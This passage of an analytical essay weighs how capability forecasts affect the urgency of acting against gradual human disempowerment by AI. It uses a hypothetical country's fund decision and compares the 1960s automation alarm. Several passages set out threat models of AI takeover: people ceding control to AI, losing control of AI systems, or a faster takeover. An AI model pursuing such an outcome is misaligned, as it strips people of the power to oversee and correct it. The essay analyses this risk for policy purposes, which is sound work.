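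Legislators could tie an indicator of human influence to action in the same way. For example, a law could require a benefits agency to return decisions to its staff whenever they caught fewer than 15 of 20 faulty refusals that an auditor had planted. The agency would then have a strong reason to find out which refusals were planted, so the auditor would have to choose them in secret and answer to someone other than the agency's minister.

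## How capability forecasts produce urgency

A law that requires action based on an indicator of human influence could take years to draft, pass and enforce. Whether legislators need to start this year depends on how much longer people will have enough influence to pass it.

Urgent warnings about gradual disempowerment combine three claims: AI will be able to replace people in nearly every role, this will happen soon, and people won't be able to win back the influence they lose. Kulveit and colleagues need the claims about replacement and irreversibility but not the one about speed, because they argue that small, steady improvements in AI would be enough to cause disempowerment. Their summary warns that decision-makers will "soon" face pressure to reduce human involvement, but the argument would also hold if that pressure came in the 2080s.

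### What a date adds

Suppose Merrow, the hypothetical country whose citizens came to depend on a state grant, decides to give them secure ownership of capital instead, through a fund that takes 8 years to set up. Merrow needs the same fund whether people will lose their influence for good in 10 years or in 40, but it has to start within 2 years in the first case and within 32 in the second.

Nobody knows when people might lose their influence, so Merrow asks two forecasters. Both think there is a 70% chance that it will happen eventually, and they disagree only about when.

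| Forecaster | Loss in 10 years | Loss in 40 years | No loss | Chance that starting in 20 years is too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects slow change | 5% | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| Expects fast change | 60% | 10% | 30% | 60% |

If Merrow waits 20 years, people will know more about AI and could design a better fund. Suppose waiting would save Merrow 5 billion crowns, but having no fund when people lose their influence would cost it 50 billion. Waiting is the better choice only if the chance of being too late is below 10%. The forecaster who expects slow change should advise Merrow to wait, because the expected cost of being late is 2.5 billion crowns, which is less than the saving. The other forecaster should advise Merrow to start now, because on that forecast the expected cost is 30 billion.

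Irreversibility matters here because it makes being late so expensive. If Merrow could undo the damage afterwards, so that being late cost only 10 billion, it could reasonably wait unless the chance of being late was above 50%. If the loss is permanent, even a small chance of an early loss is worth acting on, but knowing that the loss is permanent doesn't help anyone estimate that chance.

The date also affects how useful a stopgap is. If Merrow doesn't start until year 4, the fund will be ready in year 12, two years too late on the shorter timetable. A rule that kept human officials in charge for two more years would cover the delay, even if everyone expected companies to get round it eventually. If Merrow has 40 years, the fund will be ready in time without the rule.

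A forecast of fast change can alter what is recommended only if the date is very close. If people had 5 years left, Merrow couldn't finish an 8-year fund in time. It would have to choose something quicker and probably worse, or try to slow AI down.

The theory of disempowerment can also imply an earlier deadline without any forecast of AI's abilities. Kulveit and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out in 2002 that a slow erosion of human potential could still depend on choices made early. Suppose people in Merrow would lose all their influence in 40 years, but would be too weak to pass the law after 25. Merrow would then have to start within 17 years instead of 32. This is a reason to act earlier, but 17 years still leaves plenty of time to wait for better information.

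### Probabilities of disaster

Kulveit and colleagues quote a much more alarming estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In 2024 he estimated a 50% chance, in addition to other risks from AI, that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He thought four-fifths of that probability fell between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. An 8-year project that began at the end of 2026 would finish in late 2034, partway through the decade he considered most dangerous.

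Duvenaud's estimate of a 70 to 80% chance of disaster by 2100 is higher but much less useful for setting a deadline, because the disaster could come at any point in the next 74 years. It also covers more than gradual disempowerment. He told Wiblin that in the most likely future, people become partly disempowered and then either fail to control their AI systems or suffer a faster takeover. The estimate also depends on his values. He would put the chance of disaster at only 5 or 10% if he thought a future of competing machines was good in itself.

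He also thinks people might live comfortably for a long time before they have to compete with machines for land or energy, although they could lose political power sooner. If he is right, legislators would have to pass protective laws while most people were enjoying cheap goods and large apartments, and would have trouble persuading them that the laws were urgent.

### How quickly AI is improving

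The most closely watched predictions of AI's abilities come from the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's estimates had changed very little by August, when it published its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

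Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI, but warned that its index might exaggerate progress by relying on tasks that are easy to check.

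Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Once it arrived, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

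The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the chance for 2027 is substantial but below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he argues that a plan must be able to work by then and must also hold up if progress takes longer. This is sensible advice for legislators, who have to plan for a range of dates because an 8-year programme can't start and stop whenever a forecast changes.

METR also measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length was doubling every four months in the original data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measure in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. The models did worse on work that required judgement. When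 METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that forecasters have relied too heavily on this kind of measure. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that the tasks AI can reliably complete in everyday research are much shorter than the extrapolated charts imply. At OpenAI, the gap widened between June and October.

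*TasteVal* (2026) tests one kind of judgement more directly by comparing how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments. At least two experts attempted each task with the same computing budget and AI coding assistant. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt, and efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. AI may therefore be improving quickly at some kinds of judgement while remaining poor at others, such as designing useful tests.

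### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that most had been too slow, although people who doubt short timelines often suspect forecasters of exaggerating. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, but he had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7%. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

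He found that even *AI 2027*, which many readers considered very aggressive, was fairly accurate, with events moving at 70 to 90% of the speed it described. He also found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

Forecasts over a shorter period were much more accurate than those Todd describes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasters' one large error was again to underestimate progress, by 20 percentage points on a cybersecurity test.

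This record is a good reason to take forecasts of fast progress seriously. It is weaker evidence about how soon people will lose influence, because most of the forecasts were about test scores. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like" was remarkably accurate about the technology but, as he has since acknowledged, mostly wrong about its social effects.

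### Whether slow adoption gives people more time

Narayanan and Kapoor explain this split by arguing that a new ability affects society only after companies turn it into useful products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. A review of their work, published on the legal site Jotwell, gives the example of a new language model. Engineers must first build it into a legal research tool, and law firms must then be persuaded to adopt the tool.

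*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) distinguishes deploying a product from getting people to use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. In an American survey, about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% the year before. Adoption can take decades even when the drawbacks of delay are obvious. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the mid-twentieth century.

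Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their theory, because they predict slow effects even if AI capabilities advance rapidly.

The time organisations take to adopt AI can move a deadline by decades. If AI can do nearly every job by 2031 and full adoption takes 5 years, people have until 2036. If adoption takes 35 years, they have until 2066. These are Merrow's 10-year and 40-year deadlines, counted from 2026, and both follow from the same capability forecast. Forecasters who argue about whether a superhuman researcher will arrive in 2027 or 2029 are disagreeing about only two years.

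*AI is not normal technology* replies that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and is no guide to what AI will have done in 50 years. It concedes that people in 2035 will probably still recognise the labour market. The reply is a good defence of the claim that AI will eventually replace people, but it leaves little reason to hurry. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further, disputing both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can put off preparing for a risk because it isn't immediate. Merrow's 10% threshold supports the second objection, since a country may need to start work on something it doesn't expect to happen soon.

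Revenue is some evidence of fast adoption. According to Todd, skilled forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. That shows customers find AI valuable, but revenue doesn't measure how many decisions they have handed over to it, because a company can spend heavily on AI that helps its staff while they still make the decisions.

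Competition is a better reason to doubt that adoption will always take decades. Air traffic control can stay old-fashioned because passengers can't choose another provider, but a trading firm that took decades to adopt new technology would lose its customers. Adoption is therefore likely to be uneven, and an average across the economy could hide the places where it matters most. For example, a government that automated its police and army would need its citizens much less, even if hospitals and schools hadn't changed.

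Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. METR found a step in that direction at Anthropic, although the company's researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, object more generally to writers who assume that advanced AI will simply dissolve human institutions. Their objection applies better to claims that AI will suddenly transform society than to Kulveit and colleagues, who describe institutions that keep working while people lose control of them.

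### What has happened to jobs

Studies published in 2026 don't settle whether AI is already replacing workers on a large scale. If it were, there would be less need to argue about adoption. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no fall in the total number of people working in those occupations.

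These results are compatible, since a company can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses anyone. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak market for beginners may therefore have other causes, at least in Canada.

None of these studies shows anything close to full substitution. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that wages may rise before they collapse, so a healthy job market is little reassurance. That is fair, but it makes their argument harder to test. If falling employment confirms the argument and steady employment is just what comes before the collapse, employment figures can't count against it. The Stanford result is a reason to watch young workers closely, and perhaps to help them, but it doesn't show whether Merrow has 10 years or 40.

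### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on dates

People with very different forecasts have already agreed on some of what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected gradual economic growth, wrote a joint statement in Asterisk with the *AI 2027* team, who expected AI to transform the world within a decade. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) supports transparency from AI developers, independent audits, and more capacity for governments to track what AI can do. It also calls for preventing AI from controlling critical systems by itself or improving itself without human oversight.

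One would expect this if forecasts mainly affect timing. The two sides would probably find it harder to agree on how much growth to give up this year for a safeguard, since that depends directly on how much time they think people have.

A limit based on what AI can do could avoid some of this disagreement. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They suggested perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely possibilities.

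Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work together, but he had doubts about using perplexity as the measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. Using it would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour and can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. Anthropic already supported the general idea. When it released a new model in September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI should advance at a rate that lets safety practices stay ahead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

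Under such a limit, no company could build an AI system capable of replacing most workers until the fund was ready, so Merrow would no longer face a deadline and it wouldn't matter which forecaster was right. But companies are likely to interpret "adequate safeguards" as ways of keeping control of their own systems, and they would be much less willing to wait 8 years for a country to change who owns its capital. A limit on new models also wouldn't stop employers and governments from handing more work to the models they already have.

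### Giving an older theorist the same forecast

Most of the urgency therefore comes from the forecast. The theory of disempowerment explains why there is a deadline and why missing it would be so harmful, but someone who accepted all of it could still spend the next decade on research if they expected full substitution in 2090 rather than 2036.

An older theorist would also have to hurry if he accepted the same forecast, and accepted that AI would replace nearly everyone and that people couldn't recover afterwards. Marx wanted factory laws at once but set no date for changing who owned industry. He would now have to set one, because his plan relied on workers whom employers needed. Weber would have to start his parliamentary inquiries while some officials still understood the work well enough to question the machines' output. Polanyi thought governments could often slow a change they couldn't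 stop. He would have a strong reason to slow this one, but he could no longer count on displaced workers finding other jobs.

The forecast would be more awkward for Winner and Ellul. Winner's temporary experiments in living without a technology would probably take more than two years to teach people much, so he would have to rely more on his other option, deciding not to build a technology. Ellul distrusted large movements, even in his more hopeful later years, but small local groups could hardly restrain the AI industry within a decade. He would have to accept a larger organisation than he liked or give up on meeting the deadline.

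None of the earlier social theorists would have to believe the forecast. Forecasts of automation had also made people hurry in the 1960s. Collingridge would probably have refused to rely on any date, because he thought attempts to predict a technology's effects usually failed. He would have advised Merrow to avoid decisions it couldn't reverse, which is good advice whether Merrow has 10 years or 40.

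## The automation alarm of the 1960s as a test of urgency

Several American writers between 1949 and 1966 had to plan around a date for full automation, which Marx and Weber never had to do. Some drew urgent conclusions and others didn't, and enough time has passed to check their forecasts.

### Wiener's warning to the unions

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, because a large company had asked him whether it should go into automatic controls. Wiener (1949) told Reuther that the right technical advice would be to build a small, cheap, fast computer, connect it to instruments such as thermometers and photoelectric cells, and let it run the machinery. He thought this would lead to car assembly lines without workers. With industry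 organised as it was, he expected disastrous unemployment and guessed that the crisis would come in ten to twenty years. If a war took workers into the armed forces, companies might automate so fast that mass unemployment followed within two years.

Wiener turned the company down, but he knew that somebody else would soon give it the advice it wanted, so he wanted the union to move first. He offered to back the union whether it helped to make the machines and kept the profits for an organisation that served workers, or tried to suppress the ideas altogether. He reasoned that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept the conditions of slaves, even if the slaves are machines. Reuther replied that he was deeply interested, but the union never went into the business.

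The Korean War began ten months after the letter, but nothing like Wiener's forecast about war happened. American unemployment was 2.9% in 1953. Wiener may have had a larger war in mind.

Wiener's later article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), is closer to the worries of Kulveit and colleagues. It hardly mentions jobs and sets no deadline. Wiener worried about machines that act faster than people can understand them. IBM already had a draughts program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner could switch it off at any time, but might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

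Wiener advised people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into such a machine is the one they really want, and to make their understanding keep pace with its performance. This is a reason to act early that doesn't depend on a forecast, because the precautions have to come before the machine, whenever it arrives. He mentioned, but declined to endorse, his friends' forecast that computers would play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years. A computer called Belle earned the title of master in the United States in 1983, just inside that range.

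### The Triple Revolution memorandum

In March 1964, a group of 26 people, including the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student activist Tom Hayden, sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) described simultaneous revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", its word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that machines were taking the jobs that gave most people their income, and concluded that "the traditional link between jobs and incomes is being broken".

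The committee drew its evidence from the previous few years. Output per hour of work rose by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, yet unemployment stayed at 5.5% or higher. The committee thought that over 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official figure. By its count, private industry's own efforts had produced only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. It expected no significant job creation in the private sector in the coming years if computers spread through the service industries, as many experts predicted. The committee refused to say exactly how fast these changes would happen, but in its covering letter it told Johnson that radical measures would be unavoidable "in the very near future".

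The committee thought that if machines produced the country's income, people would need a claim to it that didn't depend on work, so it proposed an unqualified right to an adequate income for everyone. For the transition, it proposed training an extra 100,000 teachers a year, spending at least $2 billion a year on public works and building up to a million low-cost homes annually. It also wanted unions to organise the unemployed and the government to use licences to regulate the speed and direction of automation. It saw automation as the way out of poverty and didn't want to stop it. Two of the signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, thought much of this programme was suited to the economy that was disappearing.

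### Simon's forecast without the alarm

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the boldest technical forecast of the period and was among the least worried. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. AGIRecord, a website that tracks AI predictions, marks this one as wrong, since no machine in 1985 came close to doing this.

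Simon thought markets could handle most of the adjustment. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from poverty, population growth and nuclear weapons. He expected average incomes of $14,000 in 1986, $28,000 in 2006 and $112,000 in 2046, or growth of about 3.5% a year. He evidently believed the economy would grow at a fairly ordinary rate even with machines able to do everything.

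Simon's argument relied on comparative advantage. The sociologist Daniel Bell explained the idea in The New York Review of Books with an example from Simon's book. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, employers will use computers mainly for arithmetic. The share of workers who are bookkeepers will fall, and the share who are stenographers will rise.

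But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a decent wage. Suppose the machine that takes dictation a hundred times faster than a stenographer costs $200 an hour to run. An hour of her work is then worth up to $2 to her employer, which was above the minimum wage in 1965. If the machine's cost falls to $10 an hour, her hour is worth at most 10 cents. She still has a comparative advantage in dictation over arithmetic, but she can't live on that wage. Simon could ignore this possibility while computers were expensive.

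Simon's case also shows that someone can expect machines to become very capable soon without thinking the matter is urgent. He expected them to be able to do any work a person can do by 1985, but he saw no emergency because he didn't think this would leave people without work or income.

### What the commission found

Congress set up a commission on automation in August 1964, during what McGee's *Confronting Automation* calls an "automation panic". Its 14 members included Reuther, Bell, the economist Robert Solow and, later, the head of IBM. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the government had appointed it to dispel fears of technological unemployment, which is a reason to look closely at its evidence.

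In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress concluded that technological change had sped up, but that there had been no sharp break and none was likely in the next decade. Output per hour had grown by 2% a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2% a year since. The memorandum's 3.5% was therefore only slightly above the post-war trend. Output per hour doubles in 22 years at 3.2% a year and in 20 years at 3.5%.

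The commission also found that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach its first commercial use and another five to have a large economic effect, so anything that would transform the economy by 1975 ought to have been visible already. But in one of its own studies, of 20 innovations, the time from discovery to first commercial use had fallen from 37 years early in the century to 14 after the Second World War, so later forecasters could not count on as much warning.

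The commission reasoned that unemployment falls only if output grows faster than productivity and the labour force combined, less any fall in working hours. It expected productivity to grow by 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, with hours falling by perhaps 0.3%. Output would therefore have to grow by about 4.4% a year just to keep unemployment steady, and the American economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5% for long. The commission, whose best-known phrase is "technology eliminates jobs, not work", blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on governments that had let demand grow too slowly.

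Its most persuasive evidence was that after a large tax cut in 1964, unemployment among workers with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6% to 5.9% in 1965, while among college graduates it fell only from 1.5% to 1.4%. If machines had made unskilled people unemployable, extra spending wouldn't have got them hired. Spending on the Vietnam War helped too, but that also supports the explanation that too little spending had kept them out of work.

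The commission was still concerned about the people who did lose their jobs. The number of farmers and farmworkers had fallen from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and many had moved from rural poverty to an urban ghetto. The commission recommended an initial $2 billion to create 500,000 public jobs for people who couldn't find other work. It also wanted a minimum family income, 14 years of free education, a national computer system for matching people to jobs, and help for families who had to move. It asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which people below a certain income receive money from the tax authorities. It rejected deliberately slowing productivity because it thought doing so would be self-defeating.

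These proposals overlap with the memorandum's, although the two groups disagreed about almost all the reasons for them. The committee wanted an income guarantee because it thought jobs were disappearing, while the commission wanted one because it thought the country had become rich enough to afford it. Reuther and four other commission members signed the report but complained that it lacked urgency. They agreed that the economic problems could be solved and thought the main obstacles were political.

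They were largely right about that. Congress began funding public jobs on a substantial scale in 1971. More than 700,000 people held these jobs by 1978, but Congress ended the programme in the early 1980s. The House of Representatives passed President Nixon's plan for a minimum family income in 1970, but the Senate never did. Congress guaranteed an income to poor people who were elderly, blind or disabled in 1972, and added a tax credit for low-paid workers in 1975. Fourteen years of free education never became national policy. Legislators were mostly responding to poverty and recession rather than to automation. Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog, remarks that the commission's description of the problem still sounds modern, while its remedies sound fairly extreme.

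### Comparison with the 2025 proposals

| | What to do | Who acts | Instrument | How soon | Hope of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1949 | Give workers the gains from automation, or suppress it | Unions | Making the machines themselves | Before a crisis in 10 to 20 years | Uncertain |
| Triple Revolution committee | Separate income from work | Government and unions | Guaranteed income, public works, licences | At once | High, if the country changes course |
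| Simon | Let markets adjust | Employers and workers | Prices and wages | No deadline | High |
| 1966 commission | Keep demand high and help displaced workers | Government and employers | Budgets, public jobs, income floor | Over the next decade | High |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Preserve people's influence over institutions | Researchers and governments | Research, regulation, taxes, indicators | Before people lose the means to correct course | Uncertain, with no plan |

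Much of the 2025 programme has a counterpart in the memorandum. It proposed using licences to control the pace of automation and having planning agencies collect data on the social effects of different rates of innovation.

The two sides disagree most clearly about what a guaranteed income does to politics. The Triple Revolution committee thought that it would free people to become citizens and that abundance would support "a true democracy of participation". Kulveit and colleagues fear that such an income would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needs them, as in the hypothetical country of Merrow.

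This difference comes from the theory of implicit alignment rather than from full substitution, since the committee also expected machines to need very little human labour. In practice, a legislator who accepted the memorandum in 1964 would have voted for the grant, and the 2025 argument would give her a reason to insist on secure ownership of capital as well. Even so, Wiener had already wanted workers to own a share of automation, and Charles Reich published his warning about dependence on government benefits in the same year as the memorandum.

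### A false alarm or an early one

The economist Yale Brozen already thought the alarm had failed when he wrote *Automation* (1966). He pointed out that the ruin Wiener had predicted was 17 years late, and that people were still predicting it for the near future. According to the blog Conversable Economist, people who hear about the episode today usually dismiss it because they think modern technology is completely different. The blog says this reply deserves caution, because claims that the present is unique often look less plausible a few years later.

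These failed forecasts are a reason to be cautious about predicted dates, but they failed for different reasons. Wiener and Simon expected the technology much too soon. The committee mistook the effects of weak demand at the time for the effects of machines. Forecasters can also err in the other direction, and most recent predictions have underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve.

The opposite reading is that the alarm was early. A 2014 post on Work's New Age, a blog about employment, argues that the worst effects of automation may still come, even though they didn't come when the committee expected. The argument is logically correct, but it can excuse almost any failed forecast. The post also said there was no good reason to expect full employment at any time this century, and five years later American unemployment had fallen to about 3.5%.

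A better argument for this reading is that the commission's reassurance depended partly on the limits of the computers of its time. The commission was right that extra spending would put people back to work, because most of the new work needed people. In 1964, Burck's *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* still described a colossal job ahead for researchers who wanted machines to match living intelligence, including the human ability to pick relevant patterns out of a mass of data. Machines now recognise images and speech routinely, and AI leads about a quarter of one leading company's AI research. If machines can also do the new work, extra spending may mostly pay for more machines. The commission had also claimed to look only ten years ahead.

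Wiener's reasoning has held up better than his predicted date. The memorandum's reasoning has held up less well, because the committee was wrong about what caused unemployment in 1964, and better computers sixty years later don't change that. The commission's test can still help avoid the same mistake. If employers start hiring young people into AI-exposed occupations again when demand picks up, weak demand was probably the main problem. If output grows strongly and employers still don't hire them, that would be better evidence of substitution than anything the committee had.

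The harm done by an early alarm also depends on how people respond to it. If a country had responded to Wiener in 1950 by setting up a fund to give every citizen some capital, it would have acted decades early, but the fund could still exist today. Suppressing computers, the other policy he offered to support, would have sacrificed decades of growth and medical progress to prevent a crisis that didn't arrive when predicted. The 1960s are therefore a weak argument against spreading ownership or protecting benefits now, and a stronger one against measures that require large sacrifices and help only if a particular date is right.
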